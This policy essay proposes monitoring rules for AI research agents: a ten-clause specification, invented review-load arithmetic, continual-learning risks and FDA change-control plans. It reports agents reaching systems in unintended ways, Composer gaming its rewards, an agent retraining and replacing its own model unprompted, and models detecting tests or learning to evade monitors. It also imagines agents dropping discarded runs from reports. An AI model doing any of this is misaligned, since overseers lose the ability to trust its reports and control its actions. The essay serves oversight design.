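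Very little is known about the minimum standards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says the controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. The companies could still agree on a common text, since the Accord also commits them to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices. The five commitments do not include any figures or require a company to publish its standards.

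The Accord refers to "unintended" access, and the White House statement to "unexpected" access. The difference could matter in an audit. By the end of June, OpenAI's responders knew that test agents were using an internal server as a message board. Nobody intended this, but it was no longer unexpected. "Unintended" is the better word, provided the company records beforehand what access it intends.

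The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies must hire an auditor a month before the standards exist. An auditor could use that month to criticize a draft, but a company could equally use it to settle on standards it knows it will pass. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees may have only a plan to review when they meet.

Audit firms have also complained. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another audit firm, calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors, but they are right about the incentive, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop for a lenient one.

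### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei signed the Accord but also wants legislation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and keep disclosing results and incidents. The main deadlines, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, are a risk report at least every six months and a report on any serious security incident within 15 days. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies would prevent companies from shopping for evaluators, which worries the audit firms.

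Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further. It proposes adding evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is the part that most directly affects research agents, since it would restrict what a company does with a new model internally. An assessor could easily check it from the dates of the first jobs on the cluster. But a fixed number of days is a poor measure of readiness, because a company's monitors might work well on the new model after 20 days or still fail after 90.

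David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for example because incumbents can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. In September, Sacks had called for product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

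The charge is somewhat plausible when applied to the power to block training, because the leading companies have already trained their current models and would have both the lawyers and the motive to argue that a newcomer's model was dangerous. It is much less plausible when applied to monitoring rules for companies with large training clusters, because the costs rise with the number of agents and fall mostly on the incumbents. A rule proposed by Anthropic deserves a careful reading, but its source doesn't show whether it is bad.

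Product liability would be a weak substitute for a monitoring rule, even under the strict European rules that take effect on December 9, because a research agent's misconduct inside the company seldom harms anyone outside it. If a safeguard that the agent weakened led to an injury two years later, tracing the injury to the agent would require the records that a monitoring rule would have made the company keep.

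### A specification for one research cluster

This example uses an invented company with one research cluster and about 70 agents that run around the clock. Each agent takes ten actions (single commands or tool calls) a minute, for a total of about 1,000,000 actions a day. The workload and all the limits below are also invented.

Ten clauses would be enough to specify the requirements. They overlap heavily with the ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Those principles include traceable identity, least privilege, auditability and interruptibility. The clauses would be accompanied by rules on research integrity, such as repeating the experiments behind a major decision.

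The specification applies to every agent that can run code on the cluster, start jobs there or change code that others will run there, including agents that are still being trained or tested.

> 1. **Inventory and identity.** Every agent must have a unique identifier that stays with it through restarts, is never reused for another agent, and appears on each of its actions. The company must keep a current list of running agents that shows, for each one, the model and checkpoint, the task and its limits, the employee responsible, and who or what started the agent.

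To check this, an assessor picks a moment at random, takes the cluster's own list of running processes, and traces each process to an employee or a listed agent. Casper and Mindermann list infrastructure for identifying agents as a research priority. Identifying agents should be easier inside one company, which issues all the credentials itself, than among strangers' agents on the internet.

> 2. Permissions. An agent may access only what its task record lists. It may not widen its own access or give another agent more access than it has itself. No agent may write to the records, the monitors or the system for stopping agents.

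The assessor should test this with harmless agents that try to break the rules. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, object to relying on such limits instead of monitoring, as some people would, because doing so assumes you can predict the failures. OpenAI had tested its sandbox but did not predict the flaws that its agents found.

> 3. Records. The company must record every action with its time, its result and the agent's identifier, along with the agent's written reasoning and a log of each job the agent starts. Agents must not be able to alter these records. The company must keep them for one year.

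Srikumar and Nguyen advise against logging everything. Their example is a bank that uses agents to sign up clients, where storing and processing every reasoning step would be impractical and the data is spread across firms that do not share it. But a single company controls a research cluster, and storing the records costs little compared with doing the research or reading the records. At 100 kilobytes an action, which is probably generous, a million actions a day would fill about 37 terabytes in a year, which fits on a few large hard drives. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products and services for monitoring, so a company would not have to build everything itself.

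> 4. Coverage. A monitor must examine every action that touches a shared service, model weights or an outside network, and at least 99% of all other actions. The company must meet the 99% minimum separately for research, training and testing, and report the figure for each.

Even at 99%, up to 10,000 of the million daily actions could go unexamined. Sampling would miss far more. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams coped with heavy traffic by logging, for example, one packet in 1,000. If ten of the million daily actions were harmful, a monitor that read one in 1,000 would come across a harmful one about every 100 days.

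Their recommendation to adjust the depth of monitoring to the risk is better. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and using the more compute-intensive analysis only on traffic that looked risky. A company could do the same with its research agents and still meet the 99%.

### What the monitor would send to people

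Suppose that 10 of the 1,000,000 daily actions are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These rates, like the company, are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor for rare events.

| | Actions a day | Share flagged | Flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,010 |

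Fewer than 1% of the flags are real. Reviewing all of them at six minutes each takes about 100 hours a day. That is continuous work for more than four people, so the company would need at least five reviewers on duty around the clock, or about 21 employees working 40-hour weeks. A company that can pay for a large cluster can also afford these salaries.

The tedium is a bigger problem than the wages. On average, a reviewer would work through more than ten hours of false alarms between real flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centers experience burnout, and that staff routinely miss critical signals among the false ones. If tired reviewers dismissed one real flag in ten, the share of harmful actions recognized would fall from 95% to about 86%.

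A lower false-flag rate would therefore help the reviewers much more than a higher detection rate. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless actions instead of 0.1%, reviewers would get about 110 flags a day, which would take 11 hours to review, and one in 12 would be real. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch one more harmful action every two or three days and leave the workload almost unchanged.

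The obvious remedy is a second AI model that reads the flags before people do. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90% of the false flags and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. Reviewers again have about 11 hours of work a day, but the number of harmful actions that never reach a person nearly doubles, from one every two days to almost one a day. That may be worthwhile, but the company should have to report both effects, because a figure for the first monitor alone would leave out the harmful actions that the second model wrongly dismisses.

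Real companies would have more to review than in this example. About 1,200 agents took part in OpenAI's July incident. At ten actions a minute each, that many agents would take 17 million actions a day and, at the same invented error rates, require more than 1,700 hours of review daily.

> 5. Detection delay. When the monitor flags an action, someone who can stop the agent must open the flag within ten minutes of the action. If nobody does, the software must pause the agent.

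The clock starts when the agent acts, not when the action is flagged. An agent taking ten actions a minute takes 300 during a 30-minute delay and 100 during a ten-minute one, so even ten minutes is a long time if the agent is copying credentials.

The company could instead pause every flagged agent immediately. At the invented rates, each agent would set off a false flag about once every 100 minutes. If a reviewer were always ready and took six minutes, the pauses would take up about 6% of the agents' working time. That loss seems reasonable for actions that touch weights or outside networks, but is probably too high for an agent that is only drawing graphs. A delay limit does not help with harmful actions that the monitor misses.

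### Approval, stopping and incident reports

> 6. Human approval. Before an agent opens a new network route, starts a job that uses more than 5% of the cluster, deletes stored data or changes a safety test, a named employee must approve the step. The company must record what the employee saw, what they decided and how long they took. No employee may decide more than 40 requests a day.

Anthropic told CAISI that people get used to clicking through approvals, so this list is short and the clause has a cap. At ten minutes each, 40 requests fill most of a working day. The recorded times would show whether anyone approved all 40 in 15 minutes. An assessor could also slip in a few requests that should be refused and count how many are approved.

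> 7. Stopping. At any hour, staff must be able to stop an agent, along with the agents it started and the jobs it launched, within five minutes and without its cooperation. If a flagged action touched weights, a monitor or an outside network, and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it was harmless, they must stop every agent on the same task. Only a named officer may restart them.

The 30-minute rule comes from the July incident, but it would be unworkable if it applied to every flag. If staff failed to resolve even 1% of 1,010 daily flags in time, the company would have to stop about ten whole tasks a day. In this clause, the type of action determines whether the rule applies, whereas OpenAI's version depends on someone's judgement of the alert's severity.

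An unannounced drill each month, sometimes at night, would show whether the five-minute limit is met in practice. People are also quicker to stop a job when stopping it by mistake would waste little work. If every long job saves a checkpoint once an hour, a mistaken stop wastes at most about an hour of training, plus the time to restart.

> 8. Incident reports. The company must notify CAISI and anyone affected within 24 hours of confirming that an agent entered another organization's systems, took over a shared service or disabled a monitor. The notice must give the times of the action, the flag, the first human review and the stop. Each month, the company must report the number of all other confirmed harmful actions and the total number of actions.

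Without the monthly total, a monitor that caught 9.5 harmful actions a day would produce about 3,500 separate reports a year from one cluster, and nobody would read them properly. The administration already wants reports of some kind. In October, the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 15 days in Anthropic's June proposal would allow a fuller account, but victims need to act sooner, so it makes more sense to require a brief notice first and a full account later.

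### Testing the monitor and revising the limits

> 9. Testing of monitors. Each month, an outside assessor must plant at least 300 simulated harmful actions of kinds the company has not seen in advance. The assessor must report the share the monitor flags, the share reviewers then recognize, and the monitor's false-flag rate.

The number of planted actions matters because small tests are imprecise. If the monitor catches 95% of 300 planted actions, its true catch rate on such actions is probably within about 2.5 points of 95%. With 50 planted actions, the margin would be about six points, too wide to distinguish a good monitor from a mediocre one. Planting ten a day would also roughly double the number of flags that deserve attention, which should help keep reviewers alert.

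> 10. Review dates. CAISI must review every limit in this specification at least every six months. Each limit stays in force until a new one replaces it. The company must repeat the monitor test before a new model starts work on the cluster.

Six months may even be too long, because the UK AI Security Institute found that models were quickly becoming harder to monitor. The old limits stay in force until the review is finished, since a late review would otherwise leave the company with no rule. Repeating the monitor test serves the same main purpose as Amodei's waiting period, but the length of the wait depends on the test results. If the monitor performed well, the new model could start in a week.

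### Whether the methods are too new to write down

A specification could lock companies into methods that are still poor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposed framework for governing frontier AI, which would depend on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions, most of which do not exist yet. Srikumar and Nguyen write that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at scale. Casper and Mindermann found that the evidence behind their ten principles varies considerably in maturity, and that multi-agent systems are still being researched.

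A badly written rule could do damage. Suppose a 2026 rule required companies to monitor agents by reading their written reasoning. If later models stopped reasoning in readable language, companies would still have to pay for monitors that provided no useful information, and they would have less money and less reason to develop better ones.

Stating requirements as outcomes avoids much of this. The clause on detection delay specifies how soon a person must see a flag, but lets the company decide whether the monitor reads reasoning, commands, network traffic or signals inside the model. A better monitor would meet the clause more easily, and the text would not need to change.

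Requiring outcomes has problems too. The methods used to measure them can also become outdated. A company might tune its monitor to the kinds of action that assessors usually plant, and score 98% while missing anything new. Assessors cannot currently check some desirable outcomes, such as "No agent may sabotage research." Nobody could measure the other outcomes without complete records, so the clause on records has to prescribe what the company stores.

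Inventories, access limits, protected logs and stop procedures adapt practices that computer security has developed over decades, and CAISI could set firm limits for them now. It would be wiser to require companies to measure and publish the monitor's detection rate for a year before anyone sets a pass mark. Goal drift, which appears in the Australian list, should stay out of the text until someone can measure it.

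Waiting for better methods would also have a drawback. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The six companies in the Accord have also promised to have minimum standards by January 31, whether or not the science is ready. Any of them could include its own figures for coverage and delay in those standards, which would give its auditor something definite to check.

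## Models that keep learning after they are tested

A rule that a company must repeat its monitor test before a new model starts work is easy to apply when new models arrive every few months, but some models now change every few hours. In continual learning, use after testing causes lasting changes to a model or its stored memory. IFP wants CAISI to set the level of human oversight for continual learning. That level should depend heavily on what changes, because people can read and delete a note in stored memory but can't read a lesson spread across billions of numbers inside the model.

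### What changes, and what people can undo

*Continual Learning in Token Space* describes an agent as a pair, (θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is everything the model reads as it works, including its instructions, its tool definitions, the conversation so far and any notes the software has retrieved. The agent's behavior depends on both, so a company can change what an agent does without changing the weights. A safety test covers only one pair, so if either part changes afterward, the result is evidence about a slightly different agent from the one now running.

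A model's weights change when a company trains it further on records of its use and deploys the resulting checkpoint. Stored memory changes when the software saves something from one session and adds it to the model's context in a later one. Copies of a model can also share notes or "skills", which are files of instructions for recurring tasks, so a lesson that one copy writes down can affect a thousand others the next day.

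| Route | What people can inspect | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weights | The training data, if the company kept it, and the new model's behavior in tests; not the lesson itself | The whole update, by restoring an earlier checkpoint |
| Stored memory | Every note, if it is text; much less if the software stores it as numbers | Single notes, but not conclusions the agent has already drawn from them |
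| Shared notes and skills | Every file and every edit | Single edits, but not what other copies did or wrote after reading them |

Text memory is the easiest to manage because people can compare versions, roll it back or branch it like any other document. But deleting a note may not remove its effects. For example, if a research agent wrongly notes that a dataset contains no test questions, runs six experiments on that assumption and saves a note on each, someone has to find those six notes as well.

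### Systems that already learn in use

The clearest case of a model whose weights keep changing is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards, and training uses these to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs tests, including its own coding benchmark, and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse.

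In a comparison between versions, the gains were modest: the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used a similar method on Tab, a model that suggests code, and needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next training step.

Composer also learned to game its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. This habit would have made its editing rate collapse, but Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward.

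Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating when real people supply the feedback, because each trick annoys someone whose reaction helps reveal the problem. That is a fair argument for a coding tool whose user wants a working edit. The safeguard is much weaker in AI research, where a false result may please the person who receives it. A researcher who has spent a month on an idea is unlikely to complain when an agent reports that the idea works.

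Text memory is already common in AI products. In November 2026, Hornstein noted in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto memory" where it keeps notes on their preferences and feedback. Changes to such a system need not follow a release schedule, because any session can add a note.

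Evidence for other systems is weaker. *The plural of intelligence*, the website of Noeri, a startup that announced $110 million in funding in November, advertises business AIs that keep learning from real work and refine their own skills and tools. Because this is advertising, it shows little beyond what the company wants to sell. Aigazine's *Grok 4.20 Posts 12.11% Returns in Alpha Arena Trading Competition* reported a weekly learning cycle during the test release of xAI's Grok 4.20 early in the year, but this could equally mean that staff retrained the model each week in the usual way.

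In all these examples, a company decided that its model should learn. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on September 16, shows that an agent can start the training itself. In the experiment, a coding agent received a routine software-maintenance task. Without being told to train anything, it retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application it was maintaining and future copies of itself. Irregular also demonstrated that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned refusals and hide recoverable information in its weights.

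Irregular was looking for conditions that make such behavior more likely, so the result does not show how often it happens in ordinary work. But Irregular wants special controls when an agent has access to weights, training tools and a way to put a new model into service. A research agent usually needs the first two to do its job, and the third is the easiest for a company to withhold.

### When safety training no longer comes last

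Developers usually give a model its abilities first, then train it to behave well, test it and build monitors for the finished model. Safety work therefore comes last, which gives it what Subramani, Arike and colleagues call the "last-mover advantage" in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of six posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They argue that continual learning removes this advantage, because everything the model learns in use comes after the safety training and can alter its effects.

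The main post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways in which an agent's values could change after release.

The simplest risk is that an agent generalizes from its work in ways the developer does not control. A developer can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty, but nobody chooses the agent's tasks at work for their effect on its values. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time. They also cite a study that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. An agent that learned from many such jobs might become more deceptive in general.

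An agent might also revise its own goals. An agent trained to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may resolve them by ranking one above the other. In an ordinary chat, that conclusion is lost when the chat ends, but a continually learning agent can save it and start from it next time. Subramani and colleagues expect some agents to go further and reinterpret many particular values as cases of one simple principle, as people do when they move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism. The result could be an improvement or a disaster, and it would be hard to predict which.

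Finally, values could spread between copies through shared memory or shared weight updates. Subramani and colleagues draw on an argument by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason, which other agents lack, to pass its values on to future copies. Dangerous values could therefore spread more readily than harmless ones.

In a research company, the three could combine without any agent having grand ambitions. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever a reviewer accepts its experiment, and it learns that reviewers take longer to accept reports that mention discarded runs. It concludes that its real job is to get results accepted, and it adds a line to the shared skills file recommending shorter reports. The next day, every agent in the group leaves the discarded runs out of its reports.

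Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Composer's tricks are a good but small example of a model learning something in use that nobody intended, though it learned habits rather than values. In experiments, cheating has spread between agents that share their work. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with live agents, also recorded unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. The claim that agents will rework their deepest goals rests mostly on analogies with human reflection.

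Subramani and colleagues add that several safeguards would weaken even if an agent's values stayed the same. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data, but an agent that keeps learning could pick it up later. Tests before release would be less informative about an agent with months of memories, because a tester can invent a large memory but cannot easily imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up in real work.

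Continued learning would also weaken monitoring. If an agent learns from how a monitor scores it, it will in effect be trained to get past the monitor. A rule that pauses every flagged agent would give it about 14 chances a day to learn this, at the false-flag rate in the invented cluster. An agent that kept notes on what it was doing before each pause would soon know roughly what the monitor reacts to. A company should therefore keep flags and pauses out of anything the agent learns from.

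### Proposed remedies and the replies

Subramani and colleagues' main recommendation is to keep learning readable and easy to reverse. They would like agents to store memories as ordinary text that people can edit, and to use them through written reasoning that a monitor can follow. Where weights do change, they want "bounded" updates that cannot carry a model arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests. They also propose:

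- giving the model a small amount of training in good character before each redeployment, perhaps every day;
- withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output it would come from;
- testing how an agent's behavior develops over a series of experiences, instead of testing one frozen version.

Withholding updates is probably the most useful of these for a specification, because an assessor could check it from logs. But it helps only with outputs that the monitor flags as bad. For example, the monitor could stop the agent from learning to write short reports only if it first detected that the agent was using a short report to hide something.

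Continual learning could also make some safety work easier. A company could correct a newly discovered fault without waiting for the next model, and monitors could also examine the agent's memory if it was readable. An honest agent that remembered what it did last week could give a better account of it.

Subramani and colleagues hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. They think it plausible that companies would instead keep such agents mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. This would limit the public's exposure, but the agents whose updates are hardest to read would then run on the company's own research cluster, where outsiders have the least visibility.

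*Perspectives on Continual Learning* collects replies from a survey of safety researchers on an earlier draft of the sequence. Eight of nine expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant drift in early "transformative" agents, meaning ones able to do most of the world's jobs. Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50%. The survey was tiny and its organizers call it low-effort, so the results are better evidence that researchers disagree than of what will happen.

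In the written objections, one respondent suggested giving a monitor read-only access to an agent's memory, so that it would have the same information as the agent but the two could not exchange messages. Another doubted that readable text would be enough, because there might be so much of it that agents could collude openly without being noticed. A third blamed hidden reasoning more than continual learning for weakening schemes in which one untrusted model monitors another, but agreed that learning could help agents evade a trusted monitor.

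Another reply was that continual learning may be closer than the sequence assumes, since agents inside companies might already share a lot through code and skill files. This seems right, and it is the most important reply for research agents, because a specification that covered only models with constantly changing weights would miss lasting changes that are already possible with a text file.

People outside the survey disagree about which route will matter most. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would be good enough, because a company that trained lessons into the weights would have to start again with each better model. Steven Byrnes thinks that if language models can learn in an open-ended way at all, inventing new fields and building on them, their weights will have to change. Both could be right, since a company might use text for everyday lessons and weight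 updates for its hardest research.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the sequence had left out wireheading, in which an agent takes over the mechanism that rewards it. One of its writers agreed that wireheading deserved a mention but considered it less central, because an ordinary model can do the same during training and a learning agent need not have access to its reward mechanism. Composer's broken commands were similar to wireheading but milder, since they determined which examples counted toward the reward without changing the reward itself.

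### Whether safety training lasts

The argument that safety training can wear off has much better experimental support than the argument about agents' goals. In most of the experiments, researchers give a finished model a little further training (fine-tuning) and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

A few training examples can undo the refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples chosen to do damage can compromise a model's safety. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 such examples undid extensive safety training. The more worrying result for models that learn from everyday use is that fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, also weakened safety, even though neither was designed to.

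Researchers have several explanations for why further training can weaken a model's safety training. *SafeAnchor* describes a study which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If a model has mostly learned to begin with a refusal, further training that changes how it begins can expose the reply it would have given without the refusal. Another study found that models tend to return to their earlier behavior when trained further, and that larger models do so more strongly.

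A third account describes "safety basins", regions of possible weights within which a model stays safe. Safety collapses suddenly at the edge of a basin. If this is right, a company could see good scores for weeks and then a sharp failure, so good past scores would be poor evidence that the next update was safe.

A developer can make a model's safety more resistant to change before further training, remove the parts of each update that conflict with safety during training, or push the weights back toward a safer region afterward. But *SafeAnchor*, which is about models trained on one field after another, argues that existing methods deal with a single round of further training and don't address the damage that accumulates over repeated rounds. A model that updates every five hours goes through more than thirty such rounds a week.

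Limiting the size of an update would not be a reliable solution either. *Can we compress backpropagation into a model?* (Cohen and Shapira, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model edited about 0.016% of a small model's weights, and the small model's score on a math test rose from 7.9 to 48.1. The edit mostly stopped the small model from running on until it hit its length limit, which happened in 93% of answers before the edit and 33% after, and taught it no mathematics. A change that small could presumably do just as much harm, so a "bounded" update needs a limit on how much behavior may change as well as on how many weights may change.

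Cohen and Shapira also trained a network that produces a weight update for a task within seconds from a one-paragraph description. The updates raised scores on 59 of the 75 benchmarks they were meant to improve and lowered them on 8. If methods like this become common, testing a model will take far longer than updating it.

These results do not apply directly to research agents. Refusals are easier to count than the behavior that matters on a research cluster, which is whether an agent reports discarded runs and leaves the monitors alone. Adversarial examples are also a harsher test than ordinary work, although the results with harmless data suggest that a model's behavior can degrade without anyone intending harm.

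The experiments also leave open whether a monitor built for one version of a model still works on the next. It could fail if the new version stops reasoning in readable language. A monitor that looks for signals inside the model could also fail if those signals move when the weights change.

A test built from old transcripts can overstate how well a monitor works on an agent that keeps learning. Suppose an assessor plants 300 harmful actions copied from last month's transcripts. The monitor may catch 95% of them, as it did last month, even if the current agent does the same things in a way the monitor has never seen. At least some of the planted actions should therefore come from the current version of the agent, with its current memory.

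### Why a changing model is harder to oversee

A model that keeps learning can change during a thorough test. METR's exercises against internal monitors lasted three weeks. At Cursor's fastest pace, a model would be updated about 100 times in that period, so a weakness that testers found on the second day might be gone, or much worse, by the end. The company could freeze a copy for the testers, but then the results would describe only that copy. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan makes the more general point that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static model.

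In the slides for an earlier talk, the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), Chan proposes cheap, fast tests that developers can run often. Chan also recognizes that a test becomes less useful the more it is repeated. A company that runs the same quick test before 144 releases a month will tend to keep the changes that pass it, whether or not they are safe. Models may also detect the test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead says that Composer sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently there.

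Slow change is also a problem for monitors that detect unusual behavior by comparing it with a record of what is usual. If the record is never updated, every useful new skill sets off an alarm. Updating the record as the model learns reduces these false alarms, but the monitor then misses bad behavior that grows slowly enough to be recorded as usual.

Every test should use the originally approved version as a reference, as well as the latest one, because a slow decline can be too small to detect from one test to the next. Suppose a monitor starts out catching 95% of harmful actions and loses 0.2 percentage points a day as the agent changes. With 300 planted actions per test, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a comparison with the previous day's result will almost never show the decline. After 30 days the monitor catches 89%, and a comparison with the original result probably will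 show it.

One test can cover a thousand copies of a frozen model because the copies are identical. If a thousand copies learn separately for a month, they become slightly different agents and each needs its own test, so planting 300 actions for each would take 300,000 actions per round. A company can avoid this by collecting lessons centrally and giving every copy the same update, but then a single bad lesson reaches all of them.

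The cause of a fault is also hard to find, because a single Cursor update draws on billions of tokens from many users and training spreads their influence across all the weights. Engineers can see that the model now edits less, but no single session caused the change. Cursor's staff solved that case by thinking about the reward, which worked because the reward explained the behavior. Text memory is easier to trace if the software records which session wrote each note and which later sessions read it.

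Rolling back a model discards useful learning even when the rollback works. If people discover on day 20 that the update on day 5 taught an agent to skip a safety test, restoring the checkpoint from day 4 removes the fault along with everything useful the agent has learned since. The company could train again on the same data without the faulty part, if it has kept the data and knows which part was faulty. Otherwise the people in charge will be tempted to leave the model running and patch it, especially if it has become noticeably better at its job.

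### How often to retest

Small risks from individual updates add up. Suppose a copy of a model updates once a day, and each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing an unacceptable change, such as a habit of hiding failed runs. Over 30 days, the copy has about a 3% chance of at least one such change (1 − 0.999^30). If 1,000 copies learn separately, about 30 of them would be affected by the end of the month.

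If the risk per update stays the same, more frequent updates quickly raise the chance of an unacceptable change. A copy updated every five hours would go through 144 updates in a month, and the chance would be 13%.

Retesting limits how many affected copies build up. If the company tested every copy once a week and replaced those that failed, about 7 in 1,000 would be affected just before each test, assuming the test caught every affected copy. Testing a random tenth of the 1,000 copies would take less work, but the sample would have only about an even chance of including at least one of the 7. Finding one might alert the company to a problem, but it would not identify the affected copies outside the sample.

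Testing every update would be stricter, but errors in the test would start to matter. A company running 1,000 copies would have 1,000 updates a day, and on average one would be unacceptable. If the test wrongly fails 1% of good updates, the company will reject about ten good updates for every bad one.

All of this assumes that the updates are independent, meaning that a bad change in one copy says nothing about the others, or about what happens to the same copy tomorrow. Real updates would often violate that assumption:

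- If all 1,000 copies receive the same daily update, the average is still 30 affected copies, but the average is misleading. There is a 97% chance that none are affected and a 3% chance that all are.
- If the risk comes from one kind of work, it will be concentrated. Suppose 100 copies do a job that carries a 1% risk per day and the rest carry no risk. The average risk is still 0.1%, but about 26 of those 100 copies will be affected within the month.
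- If copies read one another's notes, one bad change can cause others, and the total could be far above 30.
- If one change makes the next more likely, the risk will grow over time. Thirty harmless-looking updates could also add up to an unacceptable one, and a calculation that counts only single bad updates would put that risk at zero.

The 0.1% figure would be hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than that, a company would need about 3,000 updates in a row without an unacceptable change. One copy updated daily would take more than eight years to reach that number. A thousand copies would take three days, but only if their updates were independent. If all of them received the same update each day, three days would provide only three pieces of evidence.

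For the same reason, a company should not send each shared update to every copy at once. It could first try the update on ten copies for a day and compare them with the rest. This would expose at most 1% of its agents to a fault that showed up quickly, but it would miss a fault that took longer than a day to appear.

A clause for research agents that learn might read:

The company must give a version number to every lasting change in an agent's weights, memory or shared files, and must be able to reverse each one. No agent may replace a model that agents run on without a named employee's approval. At least once a week, the company must test each learning agent against the version it originally approved. An agent that fails or misses this test must stop learning and return to an approved version.

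The requirement for approval comes from Irregular's experiment. Version numbers are standard in software and would take little work to add to text files. The weekly interval is a placeholder, since it is based on an invented risk. A company could justify a longer interval for an agent whose only memory is a short text file that someone reads, or a regulator could approve a plan for the changes in advance.

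Comparing models with the approved version takes the most work, and companies that let many copies learn separately would have to do the most of it. This is reasonable, because those companies would be running the most untested agents. The extra work would also give them a reason to use shared updates or text memory, which are easier to check. But ease of checking shouldn't be the only consideration, since a fault in a shared update reaches every copy.

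## Existing rules for software that keeps learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical AI in advance. More patient data could improve the models in many devices, but the evidence that a device is safe comes from the version the FDA reviewed. The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for systems it classes as high-risk. Under both, the developer has to describe beforehand what the system may learn, which is much easier for software that reads lung scans than for an agent that looks for new ways to train models.

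### Approving a change before it happens

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device must normally apply to FDA again before selling the new version. A December 2022 law made an exception for changes covered by a "predetermined change control plan", which FDA reviews along with the device. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan as the 2024 edition, which explains each at length.

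A plan begins by describing the changes the manufacturer intends to make. FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer has to state how often it will update the devices, whether they will all get the same updates, and whether software or a person will implement them. FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers limit what those updates can do.

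The next part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it. Developers must not have access to the test data. The manufacturer compares each new version with the original and current versions, using pass marks it set beforehand, and does not release a version that fails. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for rolling back a bad update, and how it will limit what developers learn about the test data through repeated use.

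The last part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the cumulative effect of them all. This is a sensible way to catch harmless-looking updates that add up to a harmful change, as long as the manufacturer knows in advance what the updates will be.

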